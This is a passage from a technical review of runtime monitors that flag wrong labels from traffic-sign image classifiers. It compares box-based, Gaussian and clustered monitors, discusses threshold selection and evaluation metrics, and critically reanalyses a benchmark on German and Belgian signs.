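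The paper gives an example with two neurons. The training images of one class, here called A, produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for the other class, B, runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

If a new image produces (0.04, 0.30) and the network labels it A, the box monitor rejects the label because the point lies far outside A's box. The pattern monitor accepts the label because both neurons are on, as they are for every training image of A.

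A single box can include a lot of space that contains no training activations. If some images of a class produce low values for both neurons and others produce high values for both, one box around all of them also accepts a low value combined with a high one. Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide each class into clusters of similar activations and draw a box around each cluster. They add clusters until the fit improves by less than a fraction τ, which the engineer sets. Enlarging the boxes after training reduces false alarms but misses more wrong labels, much as raising γ does.

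Box monitors also need little memory and computing time. Each box stores two numbers per neuron, regardless of the number of training images. On handwritten digits, Henzinger and colleagues built their monitor in 8 seconds and checked 10,000 images in 2 seconds while watching four layers. When they ran the pattern monitor on one layer of 40 neurons, building it took 48 seconds and checking the images took 17. With 84 neurons, it used up the computer's 8 GB of memory. On GTSRB, the box monitor took 9.2 seconds to check 12,630 test images on a laptop, or about 0.7 milliseconds per image.

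### One odd training image can stretch a box

A box has to contain the activations of every image used to build it, so a single outlier can enlarge it considerably. Misclassified training images are likely outliers. If the network classifies a blurred training image of a 50 sign as 80, the activations for that image probably look nothing like those for other 50 signs. Including them in the box for 50 would make the monitor accept a range of unusual activations.

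Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues left misclassified images out when they built their monitors, and Henzinger and colleagues report that this reduced missed errors. Guérin and colleagues measured the effect on Outside-the-Box, using one box per class and no clusters, in the 54 scenarios of their comparison of OOD and OMS scoring. These scenarios included everyday photographs and house numbers but no traffic signs. Leaving out the misclassified images raised mean recall, the share of wrong labels that the monitor withheld, from 0.75 to 0.77. Mean precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimals, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

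Removing misclassified training images brings a small but consistent gain, and it takes almost no extra work because the engineer already knows the correct labels. One of the networks misclassified 127 of 50,000 training images. A sign classifier may misclassify even fewer. The one in the stop-sign experiment had a training accuracy of 99.98%, which would mean about eight errors in GTSRB's 39,209 training images.

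### Tests with signs missing from training

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on held-out classes. For GTSRB, they report results with up to 20 of the 43 classes known. They clustered more coarsely than for the other datasets (τ = 0.3 instead of 0.07) and enlarged the boxes by 10%, because the sign classes had too few training images to fill the boxes properly. GTSRB averages about 900 training images per class, compared with 5,000 or 6,000 in the other three datasets.

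The paper shows the GTSRB results only as bars, so exact detection rates aren't available. Its known classes follow the order of the dataset, which begins with the speed limits. With nine or more known classes, the training data included every speed limit, and most of the held-out signs were warning triangles and blue discs, which are probably easier to detect than an unknown speed limit. Henzinger and colleagues also tried other orders and found no significant effect on the monitor's performance, though they give no separate figures for traffic signs.

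A second version of the test also used the test images of the known classes to build the boxes. This was certain to eliminate false alarms, because a box monitor never rejects an image that helped to build it. Detection of novel classes often barely changed. This version shows what the monitor could do if the training data covered every activation that a known sign can produce.

Henzinger and colleagues call such a monitor "converged" and prove that its warnings are always genuine in a stronger sense than in the 2018 paper, meaning that the image does not belong to the predicted class. The proof is sound, but nobody can confirm that a monitor for real road signs has converged, since the next faded or dirty sign may produce a value just outside the box. They report that the GTSRB monitor had not converged sufficiently. Ferreira and colleagues independently tested Outside-the-Box on traffic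 signs in their 2021 benchmark.

### Typical values instead of extreme ones

Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, avoid the problem of outliers by using averages. For each neuron i and class c, their monitor calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the activations in training. It then accepts values in the interval

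[μ − kσ, μ + kσ]

with k usually about 2. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, this interval contains about 95% of them.

Suppose a neuron's values are around 1.0 for 99 training images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 3.0 for one odd image. A box would extend to 3.0. The mean over all 100 images is 1.02 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the Gaussian interval runs only from about 0.6 to 1.5.

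The monitor counts the neurons whose values lie within their intervals and raises an alarm if the count falls below a threshold. It doesn't require every neuron to be within its interval, because each interval excludes about 5% of normal values. With 84 independent neurons, the chance that all of them are inside for a familiar sign is 0.95⁸⁴, or about 1.3%, so that rule would reject nearly every familiar sign.

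In the held-out-class test, the Gaussian monitor performed about as well as Outside-the-Box or better, and its advantage was clearest on everyday photographs. On GTSRB, the curves for both monitors show detection rates between roughly 85% and just under 100%. The "false alarm rate" in this comparison is the share of flagged images that belong to known classes, and it reached about 60% at some points on the GTSRB curves. This measure depends heavily on the share of test images that belong to known classes. If only 5% do, a monitor that flags every image has a "false alarm rate" of 5%, even though it rejects every familiar sign.

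The researchers also adjusted the voting threshold for each run to match the false alarm rate of Outside-the-Box, whereas a car would need a single threshold. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes had low detection rates or high false alarm rates, and that this is a problem for industrial use.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and in the paper's histograms some neurons fit it well and others less so. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues instead recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and guarantees that at least 1 − 1/k² of the values lie within k standard deviations of the mean. For k = 2, that is only 75%. Guaranteeing 95% requires k ≈ 4.5, and intervals that wide would miss many unusual activations.

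### Combining clusters and averages

The Gaussian monitor treats each neuron separately, so, like a single large box, it may accept a combination of values that never occurred in training. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) adds the clusters from Outside-the-Box. The method divides the correctly classified training images of each class into clusters, then calculates the Gaussian intervals within each cluster. In operation, the monitor finds the clusters whose centres are nearest to the new image's activations and takes a vote across neurons using those clusters' intervals.

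They tested this on GTSRB and counted only wrong labels, leaving out any altered or unfamiliar image that the network still classified correctly. The threshold allowed alarms on 10% of correctly classified familiar signs. The table gives the share of wrong labels that each monitor caught. The two monitors without clusters use different layers, and the monitor in the last column is close to the original Gaussian monitor.

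| Source of the wrong labels | Three clusters, last hidden layer | No clusters, last hidden layer | No clusters, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs | 49.93% | 21.65% | 41.13% |
| Chinese signs | 62.83% | 36.44% | 49.14% |
| Everyday photographs | 75.00% | 53.91% | 70.31% |
| Textures | 76.56% | 64.84% | 73.44% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.45% | 27.90% | 42.07% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 80.42% | 46.12% | 80.20% |
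| Changed contrast | 97.26% | 87.87% | 97.26% |
| Blur | 38.68% | 20.82% | 28.72% |
| Rotation | 48.28% | 26.42% | 46.50% |
| Inverted colours | 87.06% | 74.62% | 75.02% |
| Changed brightness | 65.47% | 46.28% | 50.69% |

The clustered monitor was best or tied for best in every row. Its largest gains over the last column were on brightness and Chinese signs, and it made almost no difference on contrast and salt-and-pepper noise. The figures for photographs and textures are all consistent with samples of 128 images, so small differences in those two rows mean little.

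Even the best monitor accepted half of the wrong labels on familiar signs and more than a third of those on Chinese signs. If a car read 1,000 familiar signs and got 30 wrong, the monitor would catch 15 of the errors at these rates but also withhold 97 of the 970 correct labels. Only about one alarm in seven would concern a real error. The monitor also accepted more than 60% of the wrong labels on blurred images.

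The researchers also found that monitors worked better with values from before ReLU than after it. ReLU turns negative values into zero, which discards information and makes a bell curve a poor fit. On everyday photographs, the best monitor using values from before ReLU caught 21.71% of the errors on familiar images, compared with 1.58% for the best one using the same layer's values after ReLU. Monitoring only a quarter of the neurons, chosen by their effect on the class score, lowered the 21.71% to 19.59%. This suggests that monitoring 21 of the 84 neurons, as in the stop-sign experiment, need not reduce detection much, though the researchers did not run this comparison on signs.

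### Measuring how far an image lies outside

Outside-the-Box gives only a yes or no, so an image just outside a box gets the same result as one far away. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, replace this with a graded score. One version counts how many monitored values lie outside the box. The other adds up how far outside they are. If L and U are the lower and upper limits of a box, the distance for a value v is

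d = L − v if v < L, v − U if v > U, and 0 otherwise

When a class has several boxes, the monitor uses the score of the best-fitting one. In the two-neuron example, an image with activations (0.60, 0.40) lies outside A's box in both dimensions, so its count is 2. The first activation is 0.08 above the box's upper limit and the second is 0.05 below its lower limit, which gives a distance score of 0.13.

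When the classifier has low confidence in its label, checking only the predicted class can give a misleading score. Another version therefore averages the scores of all classes, weighted by their softmax outputs. The distance from the same image to B's box is 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.57. If the softmax outputs are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.26, twice the score for A alone.

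The method also extends to convolutional layers, which detect the same feature at many positions in the image. For each feature, the monitor records the lowest and highest values and the fraction of positions where the feature is on. It doesn't record every position because that would make it sensitive to where the sign sits in the crop. The monitor also uses these fractions to cluster the images, following the on/off idea from 2018, and then uses boxes to record the values in each cluster.

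Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the score on classifiers for everyday photographs, not traffic signs. For a classifier with 100 classes, the weighted count had an AUROC of 88.65% on very different images, compared with 77.76% for the maximum softmax probability. It had no advantage on images of similar but unknown classes (79.96% against 80.27%). Adding earlier layers improved detection of very different images but worsened detection of similar ones, because similar images share edges and textures with the known classes. Foreign signs look much like domestic ones, so they are probably among the similar images that are harder to detect.

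## Setting the alarm threshold and scoring the monitor

The threshold on a monitor's anomaly score determines how many correct labels the car loses and how many wrong ones it still receives.

### One monitor and 1,000 signs

In a hypothetical test, a classifier reads 1,000 signs and misreads 40. The monitor catches 30 of the errors but also withholds 48 of the 960 correct labels.

| | Withheld | Accepted |
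|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 30 (TP) | 10 (FN) |
| Correct label | 48 (FP) | 912 (TN) |

The abbreviations stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives, where "positive" means withheld. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct labels that the monitor withholds, and the missed-error rate is the share of wrong labels that it accepts, or 1 minus the recall. Precision is again the share of withheld labels that are wrong. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Ferreira and colleagues report in their benchmark, combines all four counts:

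MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

The last column of the next table shows the same monitor with a better classifier, which misreads 4 signs in 1,000. If the false-alarm and missed-error rates stay the same, the monitor catches 3 of the 4 errors and withholds about 50 correct labels.

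| Measure | 40 signs misread | 4 signs misread |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 48/960 = 5% | 5% |
| Missed-error rate | 10/40 = 25% | 25% |
| Recall | 30/40 = 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 30/78 = 38% | 6% |
| MCC | 0.51 | 0.20 |

With the first classifier, the monitor withholds 1.6 correct labels for every error it catches. With the better one it withholds about 17, because there are far fewer errors to catch and just as many correct labels to withhold by mistake. A useful monitor can therefore stop being worth using when the classifier improves.

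Precision rises when classifier errors are more common. If a test set contains so many novel signs that the classifier misreads 500 of 1,000, the same rates give 375 justified alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 94%. Precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in normal traffic, where errors are much rarer.

### Three ways to choose a threshold

The simplest method uses only familiar images and sets the threshold so that a small share of them lies beyond it. In their runway experiment, Dario and colleagues did this for the monitor that measured four image properties, and they give 1% as an example share. Cutting off 1% at each end of each property's range would reject at most 8% of images like those in training, but the monitor rejected 19% of the ordinary test images. Some of those images lay outside the permitted approach, and the actual setting may not have been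 1%, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a team should check any such threshold on signs it did not use to build the monitor.

A fixed false-alarm budget is the share of correct labels the vehicle can tolerate losing. If that share is 5%, the team sorts the scores of correctly labelled validation signs and, with 960 such signs, sets the threshold between the 48th and 49th highest. This requires no examples of wrong labels or unfamiliar images. A budget of 0.1% would require many more signs, because with 960 the threshold would depend on a single image. The budget holds only in conditions similar to those in the validation data, since snow can push the scores of correctly read signs above the threshold.

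If the validation set includes enough errors, the team can try every possible threshold and keep the one that scores best on some measure. Two common choices are

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

g-mean = √(recall · share of correct labels accepted)

Suppose the monitor in the example has three possible thresholds. The middle one gives the results above.

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 40) | Correct labels withheld (of 960) | F1 | g-mean |
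|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 144 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 30 | 48 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| High | 22 | 10 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

F1 is highest at the high threshold and g-mean at the low one, while a 5% budget leads to the middle one. F1 depends on how common errors are in the validation set. If the team copies the errors until they make up half the set, F1 is also highest at the low threshold. The g-mean does not depend on the proportion of errors, but it gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of accepted correct labels, so here catching 0.4 more errors counts as much as accepting 9.6 more correct labels.

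A clearer way to choose the threshold is to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed error. In this example, the low threshold is best if that number is above 16, the middle threshold if it is between about 5 and 16, and the high threshold if it is below about 5.

### Why tuning on the test's own unfamiliar images flatters a monitor

Suppose correctly read German signs mostly score between 0 and 4 on a monitor, photographs of frogs between 8 and 10, and novel Belgian signs between 3 and 6. A team that tunes the threshold with half of its frog photographs might set it at 7. When tested on the other half, the monitor would catch every frog with almost no false alarms, but on the road it would accept every Belgian sign.

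When the tuning and test sets contain the same kind of unfamiliar image, the test measures how well the monitor works if its designers know in advance which kind it will encounter. This is true even if the two sets share no images. Designers who had that knowledge could usually add such images to the classifier's training data instead.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured the effect of this knowledge. They tested four monitoring methods on the same three image collections and two network designs as Guérin and colleagues, again without traffic signs. Each of the resulting 24 monitors faced nine threats, the same kinds of unfamiliar input as in that comparison. The target was always to reject wrong labels. For each threat, they chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

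- familiar images only
- familiar images and other examples of the threat in the test
- familiar images and the eight other threats
- familiar images and all nine threats

The second set gave the best results, and Dang and colleagues conclude that a team cannot expect comparable performance against a threat it did not foresee. They suggest that this casts doubt on earlier evaluations that assumed the threat was known. One such evaluation is the comparison by Guérin and colleagues, which used best-F1 thresholds. Dang and colleagues analyse their results by ranks and significance tests, so they do not report how large the advantage typically is.

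Thresholds tuned for g-mean worked better when they were set on familiar images alone than when the eight other threats were added. Those threats included altered images that the network still read correctly and barely visible attacks that it misread. The scores for correct and wrong labels therefore spread out and overlapped, which moved the threshold away from the value needed for the tested threat.

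In 116 of 864 trials, the threshold with the best F1 was so low that the monitor rejected every test image. This can happen when most labels in the tuning set are wrong. If 900 of 1,000 are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95, but a g-mean of 0.

For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximizes g-mean on familiar images. This method beat the common rule of accepting 95% of correct labels on F1 and g-mean, but the 95% rule had better precision and fewer false alarms. Those advantages may matter more for a sign reader that makes few errors. Tuning with g-mean also requires examples of errors, and a classifier with 99.5% accuracy makes only about 21 on 4,209 validation images.

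### Automated tuning with Monitizer

Many monitors have several settings besides the threshold, such as the number of clusters or the width of the accepted intervals. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source tool that searches for good settings automatically. The user supplies a network and its familiar images, chooses one or more of the 19 monitors in the library, and states a goal, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones.

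The tool then tries combinations of settings. It can pick them at random, work through a regular grid, or follow the gradient, adjusting the settings step by step in the direction that improves the result. It scores each combination on a validation set, then tests the best one on separate images and reports a result for each kind of unfamiliar input. If the user wants to detect two kinds at once, the tool repeats the search with different weights for each and plots the trade-off. In the experiments, a run took between 105 seconds and 4.7 hours.

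The library includes GTSRB, but Azeem and colleagues report no results for traffic signs. Their main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. They tuned four monitors by random search to detect everyday photographs while accepting at least 70% of familiar digits. The table gives the share of images that each monitor flagged.

| Monitor | Familiar digits | Photographs (tuning goal) | Japanese characters | Noisy digits | Blurred digits |
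|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 91% | 29% | 20% |
| Energy | 3% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 6% |
| ODIN | 17% | 2% | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| Box | 9% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The Gaussian monitor detected nearly all the photographs, but it flagged noisy digits no more often than ordinary ones and blurred digits less often. Testing it only on photographs would have hidden this. It used almost all of the 30% false-alarm allowance, whereas the energy monitor used only 3%, so the table does not show which would be better at the same false-alarm rate. The box monitor and ODIN flagged photographs less often than familiar digits, so the random search evidently found poor settings for them.

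Monitizer can also calculate a confidence interval for a measured rate p from n images:

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the running example, the recall of 30 out of 40 has an interval of 62% to 88%. The false-alarm rate has a narrower interval, 3.6% to 6.4%, because it comes from 960 labels. Both intervals should be wider if the images include repeated views of the same signs.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

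Recall and precision describe the monitor's decisions but not their effect on the vehicle. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures of that effect. They require two scores for each situation, one for safety and one for progress with the vehicle's task. Averaged over all test situations, the measures are:

- **Safety Gain** = safety with the monitor − safety without it
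- **Residual Hazard** = safety with a perfect classifier − safety with the monitor
- **Availability Cost** = progress without the monitor − progress with it

The simplest version for a classifier sets the safety score to 0 when the monitor accepts a wrong label and to 1 otherwise. The progress score is 0 when the monitor withholds a correct label and 1 otherwise. With n test images, this gives

Safety Gain = TP/n, Residual Hazard = FN/n, Availability Cost = FP/n

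In the running example, Safety Gain is 0.030, Residual Hazard is 0.010 and Availability Cost is 0.048. The first two add up to 0.040, the classifier's error rate. With the better classifier, the three values become 0.003, 0.001 and 0.050, so Safety Gain falls to a tenth while Availability Cost hardly changes.

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to a network with 79% accuracy on everyday photographs, and changed the brightness of the test images to create unfamiliar ones. They compared two monitors that used the same method to find outliers, one in features from the classifier and the other in features from a separate autoencoder. Each monitor's threshold rejected 30% of the training images. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

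| Source of features | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 57% | 45% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 23% | 23% |

The classifier-based monitor had about half the Availability Cost of the autoencoder monitor, but its recall equalled its false-alarm rate: it withheld wrong and correct labels equally often, so withholding labels at random would have worked as well. The autoencoder monitor did somewhat better than chance, but it withheld nearly half of the correct labels. When the researchers instead counted every brightened image as a threat, whether or not its label was correct, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the classifier-based one.

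The same paper shows how much the scores can change when they measure the vehicle's performance instead of the detector's. In 53 driving simulations, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and a monitor stopped the car if it flagged a possible fault in the images or the pedestrian detector. Scored by the detector's errors, the monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.187 and an Availability Cost of 0.065. Scored by accidents and driving time, it prevented half of the accidents, with a Safety Gain of 0.075, but the Availability Cost rose to 0.800. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation, so even a low error rate per image could eliminate most of the driving time.

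### When some errors do more harm

The simple version treats all wrong labels as equally dangerous. Guerin and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for road signs, since misreading a 30 limit as 20 is less serious than misreading a stop sign as a 30 limit.

Suppose that 10 of the 40 errors in the running example are a 30 sign read as 80, and the other 30 errors are an 80 sign read as 70. Each error of the first kind counts as 10 points of harm, and each of the second kind counts as 1. A wrong label does no harm if a monitor withholds it. The points, like the counts, are invented. Monitor A is the one from the running example. Monitor B catches fewer errors but more of the dangerous ones.

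| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| "30 read as 80" caught (of 10) | 4 | 9 |
| "80 read as 70" caught (of 30) | 26 | 13 |
| Correct labels withheld | 48 | 48 |
| Stop signs among these | 1 | 6 |
| Safety Gain, all errors equal | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Safety Gain, weighted by harm | 0.066 | 0.103 |
| Safety Gain, also counting withheld stop signs | 0.056 | 0.043 |

Monitor A is better if all errors count equally, but Monitor B is better if misreading a 30 sign as 80 counts more than 2.6 times as much as misreading an 80 sign as 70.

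The last row assumes that the car treats a missing label as a missing sign, so each correct "stop" label the monitor withholds also counts as 10 points of harm. This puts Monitor A ahead again. Monitor B would keep its lead if each withheld stop label counted as less than 7.4 points, which might be reasonable if the car slows down whenever it has no label. The ranking of the two monitors therefore depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

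Guerin and colleagues found a case of harmful false alarms in a system that chooses emergency landing sites for drones. Its monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 when they scored its decisions on individual sites, but only 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can be dangerous because there may be no other safe one, and on some images the monitor made the outcome worse.

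### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. It can also measure how well the scores separate wrong labels from correct ones. Either way, it summarizes all thresholds in one number. The monitor in the running example has the same AUROC at all three thresholds, about 92% if straight lines connect the points on the curve. But it withholds 180 of the 1,000 labels at the low threshold, 78 at the middle one and 32 at the high one. A car that passes 100 signs an hour would therefore have no usable label for about 18, 8 or 3 of them. AUROC also stays the same when errors become rarer, even though far fewer alarms are then justified.

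The FPR95 refers to a particular threshold, but that threshold depends on the unfamiliar images in the test, so an engineer who doesn't know what the car will encounter cannot set it in advance.

A vehicle engineer also needs to know how the alarms are spread over time. A car may photograph a sign 30 times as it approaches. If the monitor withholds 5% of correct labels at random, it will withhold at least one of the 30 labels for 79% of signs, but the car will still get many usable labels for almost every sign. If the monitor instead withholds all 30 labels for one faded sign in twenty, the car will get no usable label for those signs. Both patterns have the same false-alarm rate per image and could have the same AUROC.

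*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, compared detection scores with the value of acting on the alarms. It checked 15 combinations of monitor and test setting against five criteria based on AUROC and similar detection or timing scores, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 checks. When it counted the downsides of intervening, none of the 15 was better than never intervening, and only 5 were better than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

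## What the main benchmark on German and Belgian signs found

In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors on German and Belgian signs and concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than one that withholds labels at random. That conclusion underrates one monitor and relies on a doubtful threshold for another. Still, some of the results are bad enough to rule out using the monitors, as configured, in a car.

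### Three monitors and two scores

Ferreira and colleagues paired LeNet, a small classifier design from the 1990s, with three monitors, one for each place a monitor can check. ALOOC tries to restore the input image with a separate network, Outside-the-Box checks the classifier's activations against boxes from training, and ODIN uses the classifier's output at a high temperature. The 79 test sets covered all five kinds of unfamiliar input that the researchers had defined, from novel classes to adversarial attacks.

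The benchmark scores each monitor in two ways. The first uses the OOD target, so flagging any Belgian or altered sign counts as a success. The second treats the classifier and monitor as one system and measures whether the monitor rejects wrong labels without also rejecting correct ones.

The table shows the results with Belgian signs as the unfamiliar images. An MCC of 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect monitor. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming equal numbers of German and Belgian images.

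| Monitor | MCC | German signs flagged | Belgian signs flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 0.01 | 50% | 51% |
| Outside-the-Box | 0.23 | 61% | 82% |
| ODIN | 0.03 | 99% | Over 99% |

ALOOC flagged the two countries' signs almost equally often, so it distinguished them about as well as chance. ODIN flagged nearly everything. Outside-the-Box flagged the Belgian signs more often than the German ones, and its calculated detection rate would be about 90% instead of 82% if Belgian signs made up only a sixth of the images.

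An MCC of 0.23 is low but better than chance. For a table of two decisions and two kinds of image, a standard significance test multiplies the number of images by the square of the MCC, and the result is significant if it exceeds 3.84. An MCC of 0.23 reaches that threshold with 73 independent images, whereas an MCC of 0.01 would need more than 38,000, more than the German test set and the whole Belgian dataset combined. Repeated pictures of the same sign reduce the number of independent images, but 73 is still easy to reach.

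### The loss of correct labels

On familiar German signs, the classifier had an MCC of 0.96 without a monitor. Adding a monitor lowered the system's MCC to between 0.50 and 0.64.

With 43 classes, an MCC of 0.96 corresponds to roughly 40 errors in 1,000 signs. ALOOC would flag 500 of the 1,000 signs. Even if it caught all 40 errors, which is very unlikely, it would also withhold 460 correct labels, more than 11 for each error caught. Under the same assumption, Outside-the-Box would withhold at least 570 correct labels and ODIN at least 950.

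The system's score fell about as much as one would expect from such losses. If the classifier is perfect, the 43 classes are equally common, and every withheld label counts as a wrong answer, withholding half of the labels at random gives an MCC of 0.57, and withholding 61% gives 0.49. But withholding 99% gives only 0.07, so the range of 0.50 to 0.64 is hard to reconcile with ODIN's flag rate if the system score works this way.

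The monitors also take some time and memory, but this matters little compared with losing half of the correct labels. With one box per class and 84 neurons, as in the original LeNet, Outside-the-Box stores 7,224 numbers, or about 29 kilobytes at four bytes each. ODIN stores almost nothing, but it needs more than twice the computation of the classifier alone. ALOOC must store and run a second network, which can easily be larger than a classifier as small as LeNet.

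### Good in snow, worse than chance in fog

Despite its performance on Belgian signs, ALOOC reached an MCC of 0.81 in heavy snow. In heavy fog its MCC fell to −0.28, so it flagged foggy images less often than clear ones.

The difference is consistent with how a monitor that restores images works. Artificial snow covers a sign in small white specks that the network never learned to reproduce, so the restored image differs a lot from the original. Fog removes contrast and fine detail, so there is less for the network to reproduce incorrectly. This explanation is an inference from how the method works, but it suggests that ALOOC's score depends on how difficult an image is to reproduce, not on whether the classifier can recognize the sign.

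Averaging results over both kinds of weather would hide that a monitor works in one and does the opposite of what it should in the other. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues say that a test should include every threat identified by a safety analysis, because a monitor's ability to detect errors can vary between threats.

ALOOC's score of 0.81 in the snow test is also incompatible with its false-alarm rate in the Belgian test. A monitor that flags half of all familiar images can't have an MCC above 0.71, even if it flags every unfamiliar one. Either ALOOC flagged far fewer familiar signs in the snow test, because the threshold or the images were different, or the two scores don't measure the same thing.

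A more serious problem is that Ferreira and colleagues made the altered images from training pictures, while the ordinary German signs in the test were new. If the alterations were too slight to matter, Outside-the-Box would accept practically all of the altered images, because a box monitor never rejects an image that helped to build it. It would still flag 61% of the new German signs. With equal numbers of each, its MCC would be −0.66, even though it would be right to accept the altered images.

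Stronger alterations reduce this handicap because they push the activations out of the boxes, but they never fully remove it. It probably affects ALOOC too, since its network was also trained on those images. The low scores on altered signs are therefore weaker evidence about the monitors than they seem. The test on Belgian signs doesn't have this problem because those signs were new to the monitors.

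### ODIN's threshold

ODIN flagged 99% of the German signs because its threshold was too high, and this has little to do with the Belgian signs. ODIN flags any image whose highest class probability is below the threshold, which was 0.0237. At a temperature of 1,000, all 43 classes have almost equal probabilities, so the highest is just above 1/43, or 0.0233.

For the score to rise from 0.0233 to 0.0237, the highest logit has to be about 19 above the average of all 43. The table shows three invented signs whose other 42 logits are equal. It leaves out the small change ODIN makes to the pixels.

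| Lead of the best logit over the average | Largest share at temperature 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02349 | Withhold |
| 15 | 0.02361 | Withhold |
| 20 | 0.02373 | Accept |

At the ordinary temperature of 1, the classifier's confidence in the first of these signs would be 99.85%, yet ODIN withholds the label. Rounding also matters, because a threshold printed as 0.0237 could require a lead anywhere between 17 and 21.

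A team could have avoided this by choosing the threshold on familiar validation signs. A threshold that accepted 95% of them would have cut the false-alarm rate to about 5% on similar images. It is unknown whether ODIN would then have caught many Belgian signs, because the MCC was computed at a single bad threshold.

ODIN's precision of 0.17 in the CIFAR-10 test, which uses everyday photographs, also looks wrong. A monitor's precision, detection rate and false-alarm rate together determine what share of the test images was unfamiliar, and that share must be the same for every monitor that received the same images. ODIN's 0.17 does not fit the other numbers in its row. It may be a misprint, or ODIN may have received a different mixture of images. Either way, the row is a poor basis for comparing ODIN with the other monitors.

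### Why new German signs fall outside the boxes

Outside-the-Box's 61% may be due to boxes that are too small, which can happen when a class has too few training images. The method has no threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain the result.

The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's activation is outside the range seen in the training images for that class. If a class has N training images and a new image comes from the same source, the chance that a given neuron is outside its range is 2/(N + 1). For the 20 km/h limit, with 210 training images, this is just under 1%. But with 84 neurons that vary independently, the monitor would flag 55% of ordinary 20 km/h signs. For the 50 km/h limit, with 2,250 images, it would flag only 7%.

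Real neurons don't vary independently, which lowers these rates. ReLU also lowers them, because it sets many activations to exactly zero and a new value cannot fall below that. But the 210 images show only seven physical signs, and dividing a class into clusters leaves even fewer images for each box, both of which raise the rates. The calculation shows that a box monitor can flag most signs of a rare class even when none of them is unusual, but it doesn't prove that this caused the 61%.

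For this reason, Henzinger and colleagues enlarged their boxes for German signs. Larger boxes could lower the 61%, but they would also accept more Belgian signs.

### Shared signs and a weak network

Counting Belgian signs with a German counterpart as novel limits the score a good monitor can achieve. If 40% of the Belgian images show such signs, a monitor that withholds every wrong label and no correct ones might flag 64% of the Belgian images and 4% of the German ones. With equal numbers of Belgian and German images, its MCC would be 0.63.

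The overlap may have lowered Outside-the-Box's MCC considerably. If it flagged shared Belgian signs as often as German ones, at 61%, it must have flagged about 96% of the truly novel signs to reach 82% overall. Leaving out the shared signs would then raise its MCC from 0.23 to about 0.43. This estimate rests on two assumptions, and the Belgian camera may have triggered some of the alarms on shared signs. The same correction raises ALOOC's flagging rate only from 51% to 52%.

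The choice of LeNet matters for any monitor that relies on the classifier. Kirchheim and Ortmeier measured how much a monitor's score depends on the network. They ran the same ensemble method on four network designs, all much larger than LeNet, with German signs as the familiar images and unrelated pictures as the unfamiliar ones.

| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.8% | 10.1% |
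| ConvNeXt Tiny | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| WideResNet-40 | 99.8% | 0.85% |
| Vision Transformer | 99.9% | 0.28% |

The share of familiar signs flagged (FPR95) fell by a factor of 36 from the first row to the last, with no change to the method. The Vision Transformer also received larger versions of the images, so its design doesn't account for all of its advantage. Outside-the-Box and ODIN would probably do better on a modern network than on LeNet. A better network wouldn't help ALOOC, because it never uses the classifier.

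### How much of the verdict survives

ALOOC didn't tell Belgian signs apart from German ones, and neither the shared signs nor the weak network can explain that. A different threshold would change how many signs it flags and might conceivably reveal a difference that didn't show at 50%, but there is no evidence of one in the data. The result is also unsurprising, since a network that has learned to draw German rims and arrows can presumably draw Belgian ones.

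The practical objection also still applies to all three monitors as configured, because a car can't use a sign reader that loses half or more of its correct labels on ordinary roads. The overlap with Belgian classes doesn't affect this objection, which depends only on the share of German signs flagged.

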